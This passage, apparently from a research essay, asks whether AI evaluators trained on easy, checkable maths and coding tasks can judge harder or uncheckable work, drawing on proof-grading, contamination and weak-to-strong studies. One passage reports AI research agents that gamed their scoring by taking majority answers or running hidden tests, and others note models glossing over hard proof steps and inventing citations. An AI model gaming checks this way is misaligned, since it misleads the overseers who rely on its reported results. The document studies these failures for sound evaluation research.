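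Average scores can also hide a grader's mistakes. Across 14 models, their grader's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.93 or higher. But when other models had to sort single proofs from IMO-GradingBench into four categories, without a solution or grading guidelines, the best was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Errors on single proofs partly cancel when a researcher ranks models by their averages, but not when someone has to decide whether to rely on one proof.

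Agreement between AI judges and human experts can also vary with which model wrote the proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory proofs, an AI judge put GPT-5's accuracy at 82% and human experts put it at 81%. GPT-5 was the only model on which the two closely agreed.

### A verifier that learned from graded proofs

One response is to train evaluators on proofs instead of answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score without seeing a correct solution. Its reward for the score was

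reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, just as a solver can reach a right answer through a wrong argument. The team had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to do the same. The verifier's reward became the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that predicted the score exactly but whose criticisms were rated 0.5 earned only 0.5.

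With this change, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. Measuring only the accuracy of the scores would not have revealed the improvement. However, the ratings come from the meta-verifier, so they are not independent evidence that the criticisms got better.

The team then trained a proof generator with the verifier's scores as rewards. With a large amount of computing, the generator fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human got 90. Mathematical experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The results are good evidence that a verifier can be useful without a correct solution to compare with, at least for contest proofs.

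In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs without human help. They counted a proof as correct if repeated checks found no genuine fault. Repetition helps when the verifier detects a fault only some of the time. If it has a 10% chance of catching a fault on each check and the checks are independent, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't recognise the fault at all, the proof passes all 64 checks and is wrongly labelled as correct for the next round. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels matched expert judgement well, which people could confirm because they can judge contest proofs.

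### Training on one format and testing on another

The verifier was trained and tested on proofs, so its success doesn't show whether an evaluator's skill transfers between formats. Researchers could test this directly by training two evaluators on the same problems, one with labels for final answers and one with expert grades for proofs, and comparing how well they judge new proofs. The difference would show how much worse an evaluator does when the format changes.

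Ospanov and colleagues ran a comparison that comes fairly close. Four language models each graded every proof 16 times, and four existing reward models each picked one of the 16 written gradings. One reward model, Math-Shepherd's, had learned from steps that lead to short answers. Across the 16 combinations of grader and reward model, the chosen grading agreed with the experts better than a single grading did in four, worse in nine and equally well in three.

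This suggests that the reward models' skill did not carry over, but the test has weaknesses. The reward models had to judge reviews of proofs rather than the proofs themselves. They were also small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 48 proofs are too few to measure small differences. The same change of format may partly explain the steep falls on Hard2Verify described earlier, but the generators and the difficulty also changed there.

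Training on the new format helped in one setting. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 27B model on graded, artificial proofs that contained flaws. Its agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a correct solution and marking scheme, but only from −0.11 to 0.06 when it had neither. The training data included flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, so even the first gain may not fully extend to new problems.

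### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a cleaner comparison because people can judge the same code in two ways. Tests serve as the answer key, and the software project's maintainers decide whether they would accept the code.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, made a small comparison of this kind in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take a person 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours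 per task.

A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score solutions to real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

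After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Some rejections were for style, but others were because the patch broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The difficulty of the tasks can't explain the gap, because both scores are for the same patches.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

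Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem whose tests require a specific function name that the task doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail. An evaluator trained on test results could therefore learn to reject good work as well as accept bad work.

The maintainers' decision isn't perfect ground truth either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

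### What step labels, rubrics and proof checkers need

Defenders of difficulty splits can reply that evaluators don't have to learn from final answers. Researchers can label the steps, write a rubric, or have a program check the proof. Each method narrows the gap between the two formats but requires something an uncheckable task may lack.

Process rewards show where an argument goes wrong, so a lucky answer no longer counts as a success. They need people who can label the steps, and for Hard2Verify this took experts about 16 minutes per step. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically, but it depends on a known final answer, which many proofs don't have. Step labels also suit designs less well than proofs, since every part of a design can be reasonable while the whole is too expensive.

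A rubric divides a judgement into criteria that graders can apply one at a time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), for example, an AI agent writes tests for existing software, and another model uses a rubric to judge whether they cover everything they should. A program also runs the tests on the working code, where they should pass, and on an empty version of it, where they should fail. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A similar check might have helped with the merged performance fixes, where the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases.

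Rubrics need criteria that people agree on, and those criteria often come from a known solution. The USAMO publishes no official marking schemes, so Petrov's team based theirs on solutions others had posted online. Ospanov and colleagues say writing a good marking scheme without a correct solution is still an open problem. For an unsolved research question, nobody could list in advance the steps that deserve credit, and a promising new approach might not match any such list.

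Proof checkers give the most reliable verdicts. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, however long or strange the argument is. No reader has to follow the argument, so proof checkers best address worries about unfamiliar styles.

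The formal statement still has to mean what people intend. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, and 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for ordinary whole numbers, but Lean will accept a proof of it if the statement declares a and b as natural numbers. A mathematician can easily spot this mistake in a one-line statement, but may miss a similar one in a statement that relies on hundreds of definitions.

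Someone has to judge whether the formal work supports the original claim. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) tested AI graders on research-level proofs that came with Lean or computer algebra code. A structured grading procedure raised their agreement with human verdicts on the code from 54.2% to 63.3%. On proofs in ordinary language, the procedure led the graders to accept fewer bad proofs but reject more good ones, and overall agreement did not improve.

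Formal proofs are also harder to produce. *Beyond Benchmarks* reported in May 2026 that models could not yet use Lean reliably for difficult research problems, and that some systems built for the purpose cost more than $50 per problem. Cost and reliability may improve quickly, but a harder obstacle is that many research conclusions have no formal statement to prove. For example, a program could check a calculation in a paper on honesty tests. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about whether passing those tests shows that a model is honest, and no one knows how to state that as a theorem.

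## How much novelty the problems demand

Some research needs ideas that nobody has had before, but competition problems don't, because the people who set them already know a solution. The harder ones can still require a method that is new to a particular model, so what a difficulty split tests depends partly on which model is being tested.

### New to whom

A method can be new to the generator, to the evaluator or to everyone. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematical generalization, give this equation as an example:

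x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

A standard method is to list every fraction that could be a solution and try each one. Here the only candidates are 1, 2, 4 and their negatives, and none works. Substituting t − 2/t for x cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Either one gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

A generator trained only on equations with fractional solutions would have to come up with the substitution on its own. An evaluator with the same training would first encounter it in a candidate solution. But mathematicians have known it since the 18th century, so it isn't new to everyone. A method can also be new to the evaluator alone, for example when a small evaluator judges a stronger model's work.

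A difficulty split can include methods missing from the evaluator's labelled examples, but it can't require a method that is new to everyone, because researchers need known answers to score it. A generator might still find a new way to reach a known answer.

### More steps or a new idea

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* distinguishes three things that make olympiad problems hard. Depth is the number of steps, abstraction is the need to work out general truths about the subject, and creativity is the need to come up with something new.

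Depth alone can make a problem hard enough for the AIME, the exam whose questions are a rough guide to level 5 of MATH. In one AIME problem from 2024, the corners of a triangle ABC lie on a circle, with AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD meets the circle again at P. The task is to find AP. A solver can place the triangle on a grid and use standard calculations to find the position of A, then the circle's centre and radius, the position of D, the position of P, and finally AP, which is 100/13.

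Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, broke this problem into four subquestions and tested models on each. LIMO-32B got them right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts (12.5%). For a stronger model, QwQ-32B, the product was 87.5% and the actual rate was 75%. Eight attempts are few, but the results fit the idea that this problem is hard because a model can go wrong at many points.

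A solver can skip most of the work by knowing the theorem that AP equals AB × AC divided by the distance from A to the midpoint of BC, so AP = 50/6.5. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* argues that creativity matters in contests like this only because it provides such shortcuts.

A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is hard for a different reason. A snail called Turbo has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he remembers its position and starts a new attempt from the first row. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across.

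The answer is three, although trying the columns one at a time could take 2,023 attempts. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that column must be empty, so he only has to get into it below the monster. He can step around the monster on its left or right through the third row, which has only one monster, so at least one way is clear. If the monster is at the edge of the board, there is only one way around, and Turbo needs a longer zigzag route. No theorem from the school curriculum suggests this strategy.

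Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the 2025 Google model answered "three" in four of ten attempts, with completely wrong reasoning each time.

A problem can also be extremely hard for people without requiring a new idea from a machine. Only about 1% of contestants got full marks on another problem from the same olympiad, but AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in Lean, solved it through a long, tedious analysis of cases. So neither the level of the contest nor the human solve rate shows how much novelty a problem demands.

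### Three kinds of generalization

The OMEGA team used programs to generate problems from 40 templates, which let them control the methods a model practised. They adapted a typology of creativity by Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, to describe three kinds of generalization:

- **Exploratory** generalization applies a known method to a more complex case. A model might practise counting the rectangles inside an eight-sided figure and then face a twelve-sided one.
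- **Compositional** generalization combines methods learned separately. A model that has practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and factorising polynomials might have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
- **Transformative** generalization replaces a familiar method that fails or becomes unmanageable. A model might practise counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, taking each number of c's in turn. The test asks for the number of n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The cases multiply as n grows, but there is a short solution. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and the only ones to exclude are the three that repeat a single letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

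The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of generalization. Exploratory gains were often large. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points on problems as complex as the training ones and by 53 points on more complex ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But the gains eventually disappeared as complexity increased. When the team trained the model on the first four levels of a common-divisor task, its accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

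In the compositional tests, the model learned some individual skills well. Its accuracy on one geometry task rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But its accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by about 6 points or less, and the two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points.

Models did worst on transformative problems, which need a new approach, and their accuracy after training was often 0%. Accuracy improved by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler versions of the problem. For matrix rank (roughly, how many of a matrix's rows are independent), training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on those that needed a new approach.

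Much of what a split between levels 1–3 and levels 4–5 tests may be exploratory generalization, which can work extremely well. In a toy task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on chains of up to four steps solved every test chain, up to 11 steps long, though every step repeated the same operation. Good results on this kind of generalization are compatible with OMEGA's poor results on the other two kinds.

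OMEGA's training results come from generators, not evaluators, and from 7B models with little training. The transformative problems may also simply have been harder. The leading models of 2026 may do much better, but there seem to be no published OMEGA results for them.

### Problems that further training did not unlock

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* tests what more training examples can achieve. The researchers sorted the 30 AIME problems from 2024 into four tiers by how well several models did on them, then fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on varying numbers of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table gives the resulting accuracy. The last row is for a public model trained from the same Qwen model.

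| Solutions trained on | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% |
| About 1 million | 100% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% |

A thousand examples were enough for the medium problems, and the subject of the examples hardly mattered. With more data, accuracy rose slowly on the hard problems and didn't rise at all on the extremely hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 itself solved the extremely hard problems 9.4% of the time, and STILL3, a model that can run Python programs, solved them 25% of the time.

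In one of these four problems, someone colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random. The solver has to find the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The simplest method, familiar to anyone who has studied counting, is to take each possible number of blue corners in turn. DeepSeek-R1 didn't settle on this method and kept trying to add up overlapping cases and subtract the overlaps, which is much more complicated here. A program could avoid the difficulty by trying all 256 colourings, which may be partly why access to Python helped.

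Another of the four problems is to count the rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided figure. The *Ladder* paper treats it as needing an unusual insight about symmetry. OMEGA, which has the same lead author, treats it as exploratory if the model has practised on an eight-sided figure. So whether a problem counts as new depends on what the solver has already done.

The scores on the extremely hard tier are less surprising than they look, because the team put problems in that tier because models scored low on them. The scores are also out of date. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that its base model averaged 98.3% on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, over 16 attempts at each. The missing 1.7% equals about half a problem. Even if all the failures were on one problem, the model solved it in about half its attempts, so the 2026 exam had no extremely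 hard tier for that model.

Models may still be weak at choosing a good approach outside competition mathematics. *General365*, a test of general reasoning published in April 2026, lists finding the optimal strategy as one of two main bottlenecks. The best of the 26 models tested scored 62.8%, though newer models may do better.

### Rating knowledge, precision and creativity separately

FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, has ratings that separate novelty from other kinds of difficulty. For its first three tiers, the problems' authors rated from 1 to 5 how much each problem required background knowledge, precise execution and creativity. Epoch AI compared the ratings with whether Deep Think solved each problem:

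| Rating | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Precision | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

The model did worse on problems with higher ratings, but all three correlations are weak. Problems that their authors considered more creative were only slightly harder for the model, and that difference could be due to chance.

Epoch AI suggests that knowledge can replace creativity. Someone who has read about a technique doesn't have to invent it, and a model has read far more than any person. One contributor believed a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

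Another possible explanation is that creativity is harder to rate consistently, which would weaken its correlation with anything. Some of the model's failures may also have come from faulty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The correlations are for a 2025 model and may not hold for newer ones.

If Epoch AI's explanation is right, even a very hard tier may mostly test whether a model can recall and apply published methods. An evaluator could do well on it without having to judge a new method.

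### Answers in the training text

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes "pretraining leakage" as one way its experiments differ from overseeing superhuman models. A model's pretraining text contains many examples of people doing tasks well, so a few labels may be enough to bring out abilities the model learned from those examples. Superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out because no human text shows how to do a task at a superhuman level.

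This problem would exist even if researchers kept every test item out of the training text. Contamination is a more specific problem, in which the training text contains test items. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of a question. One MATH500 question starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7.

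The next table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 problems, against 2.4% for the Llama model. The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, so the sharp fall to 0% suggests that the models had seen many of the older problems and were not just good at guessing how problems end.

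Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH500 score rose, but the same kind of training did little for a Llama model or made it worse. Some of Qwen's rise came from adapting to the format of the questions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. The team concludes that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

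### How memorised answers affect a split

Researchers can withhold the labels for hard items during fine-tuning, but they can't withhold data the model was already trained on. If a Qwen2.5 model has memorised MATH problems, levels 4 and 5 may not be new to it even when it is fine-tuned only on levels 1 to 3.

Memorised answers raise scores, and they can also distort a comparison between easy and hard labels. In a hypothetical example, a model has memorised the answers to 50 of 100 hard problems. It retrieves only 15 of them without training, but all 50 after training on either easy or hard labels.

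| Problems solved | No training | Easy labels | Hard labels | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 memorised problems | 15 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 unseen problems | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| All 100 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80% |

Easy labels appear nearly as good as hard ones on the full test, but they provide only a third of the benefit on problems the model hasn't seen. An uncheckable task resembles the unseen problems, because nobody could have put a reliable answer to it in the training text.

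An evaluator could also use memorised answers, since it would only have to compare a solution's final answer with the memorised one. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did better on MATH than on the olympiad sets, and some of that gap may therefore come from earlier exposure to the MATH problems.

The original MATH split by Sun, Yu and colleagues used Llemma, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Memory probably does not fully explain Llemma's results, since the outcome reward model's verdicts matched the process reward model's more closely than they matched the answer key. But anyone repeating the split with a Qwen2.5 model would need to test it on newer problems before attributing its success to easy labels.

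### Changing a problem so that the old method fails

Researchers can also make familiar problems less familiar, which *MATH-Perturb* (2025) does in two ways. A simple perturbation changes a problem without affecting how to solve it, while a hard perturbation changes the wording slightly so that the problem needs a different and more difficult solution. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the problems all come from level 5 of MATH, and the original methods fail on the hard versions.

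The solution to the earlier polynomial exercise multiplies by x² − 1 to clear the fraction in n/(n² − 1). A simple perturbation could give the values for n from 3 to 8 instead of 2 to 7. A hard perturbation could give a polynomial of degree 5 that equals 2ⁿ for n from 0 to 5, with the task of finding its value at 6. Multiplying by x² − 1 doesn't help here because there is no fraction to clear. The right answer is 63, but a solver who continued the pattern of powers of 2 would answer 64.

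A solver who knows the general rule for polynomials of degree 5 can solve both versions the same way, so the hard perturbation is new only to someone who relied on the trick.

An evaluator that associates a familiar technique with correct solutions might approve the technique where it no longer applies. An ordinary split between levels 3 and 4 might not reveal this weakness if most techniques in its solutions still work.

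### Does judging a new idea need novelty?

One reason for optimism is that whether a step is correct doesn't depend on how someone thought of it. Coming up with t − 2/t takes insight, but an evaluator can check it with routine algebra, by expanding the brackets and confirming that the terms cancel. For the snail problem, it has to confirm that the column below the monster is clear and that the third row has only one monster. If evaluators trained on easy problems learn to recognise sound steps, as Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest, they may be able to judge ideas they couldn't have come up with themselves.

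The opposing argument is that new methods often come with new definitions and lemmas (intermediate results that a proof relies on). An evaluator then has to judge whether the definitions make sense and whether each lemma is true and applies, without having seen the mistakes people typically make with the newly defined objects. Experience with familiar objects can mislead even experts. Many 19th-century mathematicians assumed that a continuous curve must have a tangent at most points, until Karl Weierstrass presented one in 1872 that has no tangent anywhere.

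The disagreement is partly about whether an evaluator can reduce an unfamiliar argument to familiar steps. The substitution takes a few lines of algebra to check. A research proof that builds a new theory might take thousands of steps, and a small chance of error at each step adds up.

Training labels can also penalize new methods. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its human graders to fault proofs that cite a non-existent or little-known theorem they can't quickly find online. The rule is sensible because models often invent citations. A mathematician who tried Deep Think on eight research problems found that in six it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. But an evaluator trained on such labels could learn to reject a true lemma because it is obscure.

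Automatic step labels could likewise give a new idea a low score if the labelling model can't use it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that rewards for correctness may teach generators to write safe, verbose proofs that imitate known ones. Evaluators trained on those proofs would then get few examples of new methods.

Strict checking could lead graders to reject even more correct proofs that use new methods. The evaluator in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It had an F1 score of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's. Suppose that each check wrongly rejects 1% of correct proofs that use familiar methods and 10% of those that use new ones. If the checks are independent, about 92% of the familiar proofs would pass all eight, but only 43% of the new ones. This difference would not show in the overall score if the test contained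 few proofs that use new methods.

No published study seems to measure how an evaluator's accuracy changes with the novelty of the method. Luong and colleagues found that their automated grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional proofs, which is suggestive but doesn't give a rate. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests AI judges on university-level proofs, has related evidence about unexpected conclusions. Some of its problems mistakenly asked for a proof of a false statement. When a solver correctly gave a counterexample, AI judges took off marks because the solver hadn't proved what the problem asked for. In another case, human graders gave no credit to "proofs" of a false statement, while AI judges accepted them. The AI judges seem to have relied on the answer the question implied, and a similar reliance on the expected could also be a problem when a correct method is unusual.

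Some checkable tasks may require methods that are new to everyone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems began with 14 that, as far as Epoch AI knew, no person or AI system had solved. It includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify. Solving one would show that a generator can find something new, but because the program can check the result without following the idea behind it, we would not learn whether an evaluator could have recognised the idea without the program.

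## Ways to test whether a split is representative

A hidden hard tier and a task no one can check may differ in solution style, answer format, how much novelty they demand and why nobody can check them. An experiment can reproduce some of these differences, but not all of them at once. The table lists four experimental designs.

| Design | What it changes | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
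|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out several features | Domain, source, format or style, as well as difficulty | Whether an evaluator relies on something specific to its training data | Tasks without known answers |
| Use tasks people do badly | How reliable human judgement is | Whether a method can do better than human labels | Tasks whose truth nobody recorded |
| Wait for the answer | Whether anyone can settle the task when the evaluator judges it | Whether the evaluator's verdicts hold up | Tasks that never get settled |
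| Use partial information | How much the checkers know | Roughly how accurate a system is | Tasks on which even the partial information is unreliable |

### Holding out several features

A researcher who trains an evaluator on levels 1 to 3 of MATH can test it on more than the harder problems in levels 4 and 5. The test solutions could come from a different subject, contest or model, or be proofs instead of short answers. Changing one feature at a time shows which changes make the evaluator less accurate. But an evaluator can pass each of these tests and still fail when two features change together.

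Suppose an evaluator can judge a solution in two ways. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, which works when the answer is short, in any style. It can also check whether the steps resemble sound steps it has seen before, which works when the style is familiar, in any format. The table gives invented accuracies for such an evaluator.

| | Short answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 90% | 88% |
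| New style | 87% | 52% |

The evaluator scores 90% on short answers in a familiar style, 88% on proofs in a familiar style, and 87% on short answers in a new style. On proofs in a new style it scores 52%, rather than the 85% we would expect if the two drops added up, because neither of its methods works there.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features. Five features that are each either familiar or new have 32 combinations but only ten pairs of features. Testing just the pairs would catch the failure in the table, but would miss one that appears only when three features change together.

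Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results from held-out domains and a larger model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent each method to a server that returned its performance gap recovered. A score of 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have with true labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning earlier methods. After five more days, the AI researchers reached 0.97 on a set of chat tasks.

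The team then applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, which is much more capable than the small models used in the search.

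A researcher who held out only mathematics would have concluded that both methods transfer well. The Sonnet result is harder to interpret because the model and the training system both changed. Anthropic adds that the scoring method in this trial was simple and the team tried only one idea. It concludes that AI researchers tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given, and suggests letting them test on several domains as they work. This could make their methods more general, but those domains would no longer be held out, so the team would need new ones for the final test.

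Some of the AI researchers also cheated in ways that depended on the tasks being checkable. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another, which had to predict whether code was correct, ran the code against tests. The team caught and disqualified both, but without human inspection both would have counted as progress. Neither trick would work on a task where most answers are wrong and there are no tests to run.

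Like the datasets that Canavan and colleagues built, all these tests still need a known answer for every item.

### Tasks that people do badly

People can do poorly at a task even when the correct answers are known. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) paired blog posts by a man and a woman and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the team knew the correct answers. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples and got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%.

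The team compared these human labels with a method that uses no outside labels, called internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of labels with a high score on

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. An example of a contradiction is labeling post A as more likely than post B to be by a man, and also B as more likely than A. Without the term that penalizes contradictions, the method could make the labels perfectly predictable by giving every example the same one.

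The search starts by labeling a few examples at random, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it does not get stuck too early.

This method reached about 80% accuracy on the blog posts, the same as training on the true labels. The annotators reached 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on 100 test examples, so the gap between them and the method is unlikely to be luck. Prompting the model with human-labelled examples did worse than this method. The annotators' labels were wrong 40% of the time even though they were completely consistent with one another logically.

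An ordinary difficulty split can't test whether a method can avoid the errors of the people who would normally supervise it, because the split's labels are correct. The blog task shows that a method can, but the researchers know this only because of the bloggers' statements. Suppose they had only the annotators' labels to score against, and the evaluators' errors were unrelated to the annotators'.

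| Evaluator | True accuracy | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 60% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 56% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the annotators | 60% | 100% |

The copier would score far higher, and telling the perfect evaluator from the one that is right 80% of the time would take thousands of examples. Researchers working on an uncheckable task are in the same position or a worse one, since they may not know that the annotators are right 60% of the time.

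Wen and colleagues faced this problem when they used their method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Helpfulness has no answer key, so they scored the assistant with another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus. The assistant scored about as high on average as one trained on human labels, but this comparison depends on how accurately the second reward model measures helpfulness.

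They also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they labeled the one containing the word "sun" as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because it can only find a concept the model already associates with the task. On an uncheckable task, researchers could not tell whether the method had found the right concept.

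### Fixing the verdict before the answer

Some tasks that nobody can check today will be checkable in a few months or years. Researchers can have an evaluator judge a solution now, store the judgment where nobody can alter it, and compare it with what experts or a proof checker later decide. The evaluator has to judge first because once the verdict on a proof is public, an evaluator with web access might find it, and researchers might adjust the evaluator until it agrees.

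First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, comes close to this design. For its first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (*First Proof*, 2026). Soon after the answers came out, experts questioned several AI solutions that had at first looked credible, according to Scientific American.

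OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company first believed its model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought five other proofs had a high chance of being correct. These judgements came from people who had consulted experts and sometimes picked the best of several attempts, so they are weak evidence of how well an automated evaluator would have done.

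The second batch had stricter rules, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems with unpublished proofs. Two or three experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

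The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them "standard arguments". An evaluator that averages its step scores could easily accept such a proof.

The problem contributors also recorded in advance how hard they thought each problem was. For problem 8, they gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the answer and the right construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. These forecasts are about a problem, whereas an evaluator's verdict is about a particular solution. But someone could have recorded an evaluator's verdicts on all 39 solutions just as easily before the referees met.

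In the third batch, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, one system chose before grading which problems to submit. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank counted as zero. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, did not submit five of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege got three right, so two of its five submissions fell short. No one knows whether it was right to withhold the other five, because the referees had nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right, and ProofCouncil got nine.

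### Evaluators on First Proof solutions

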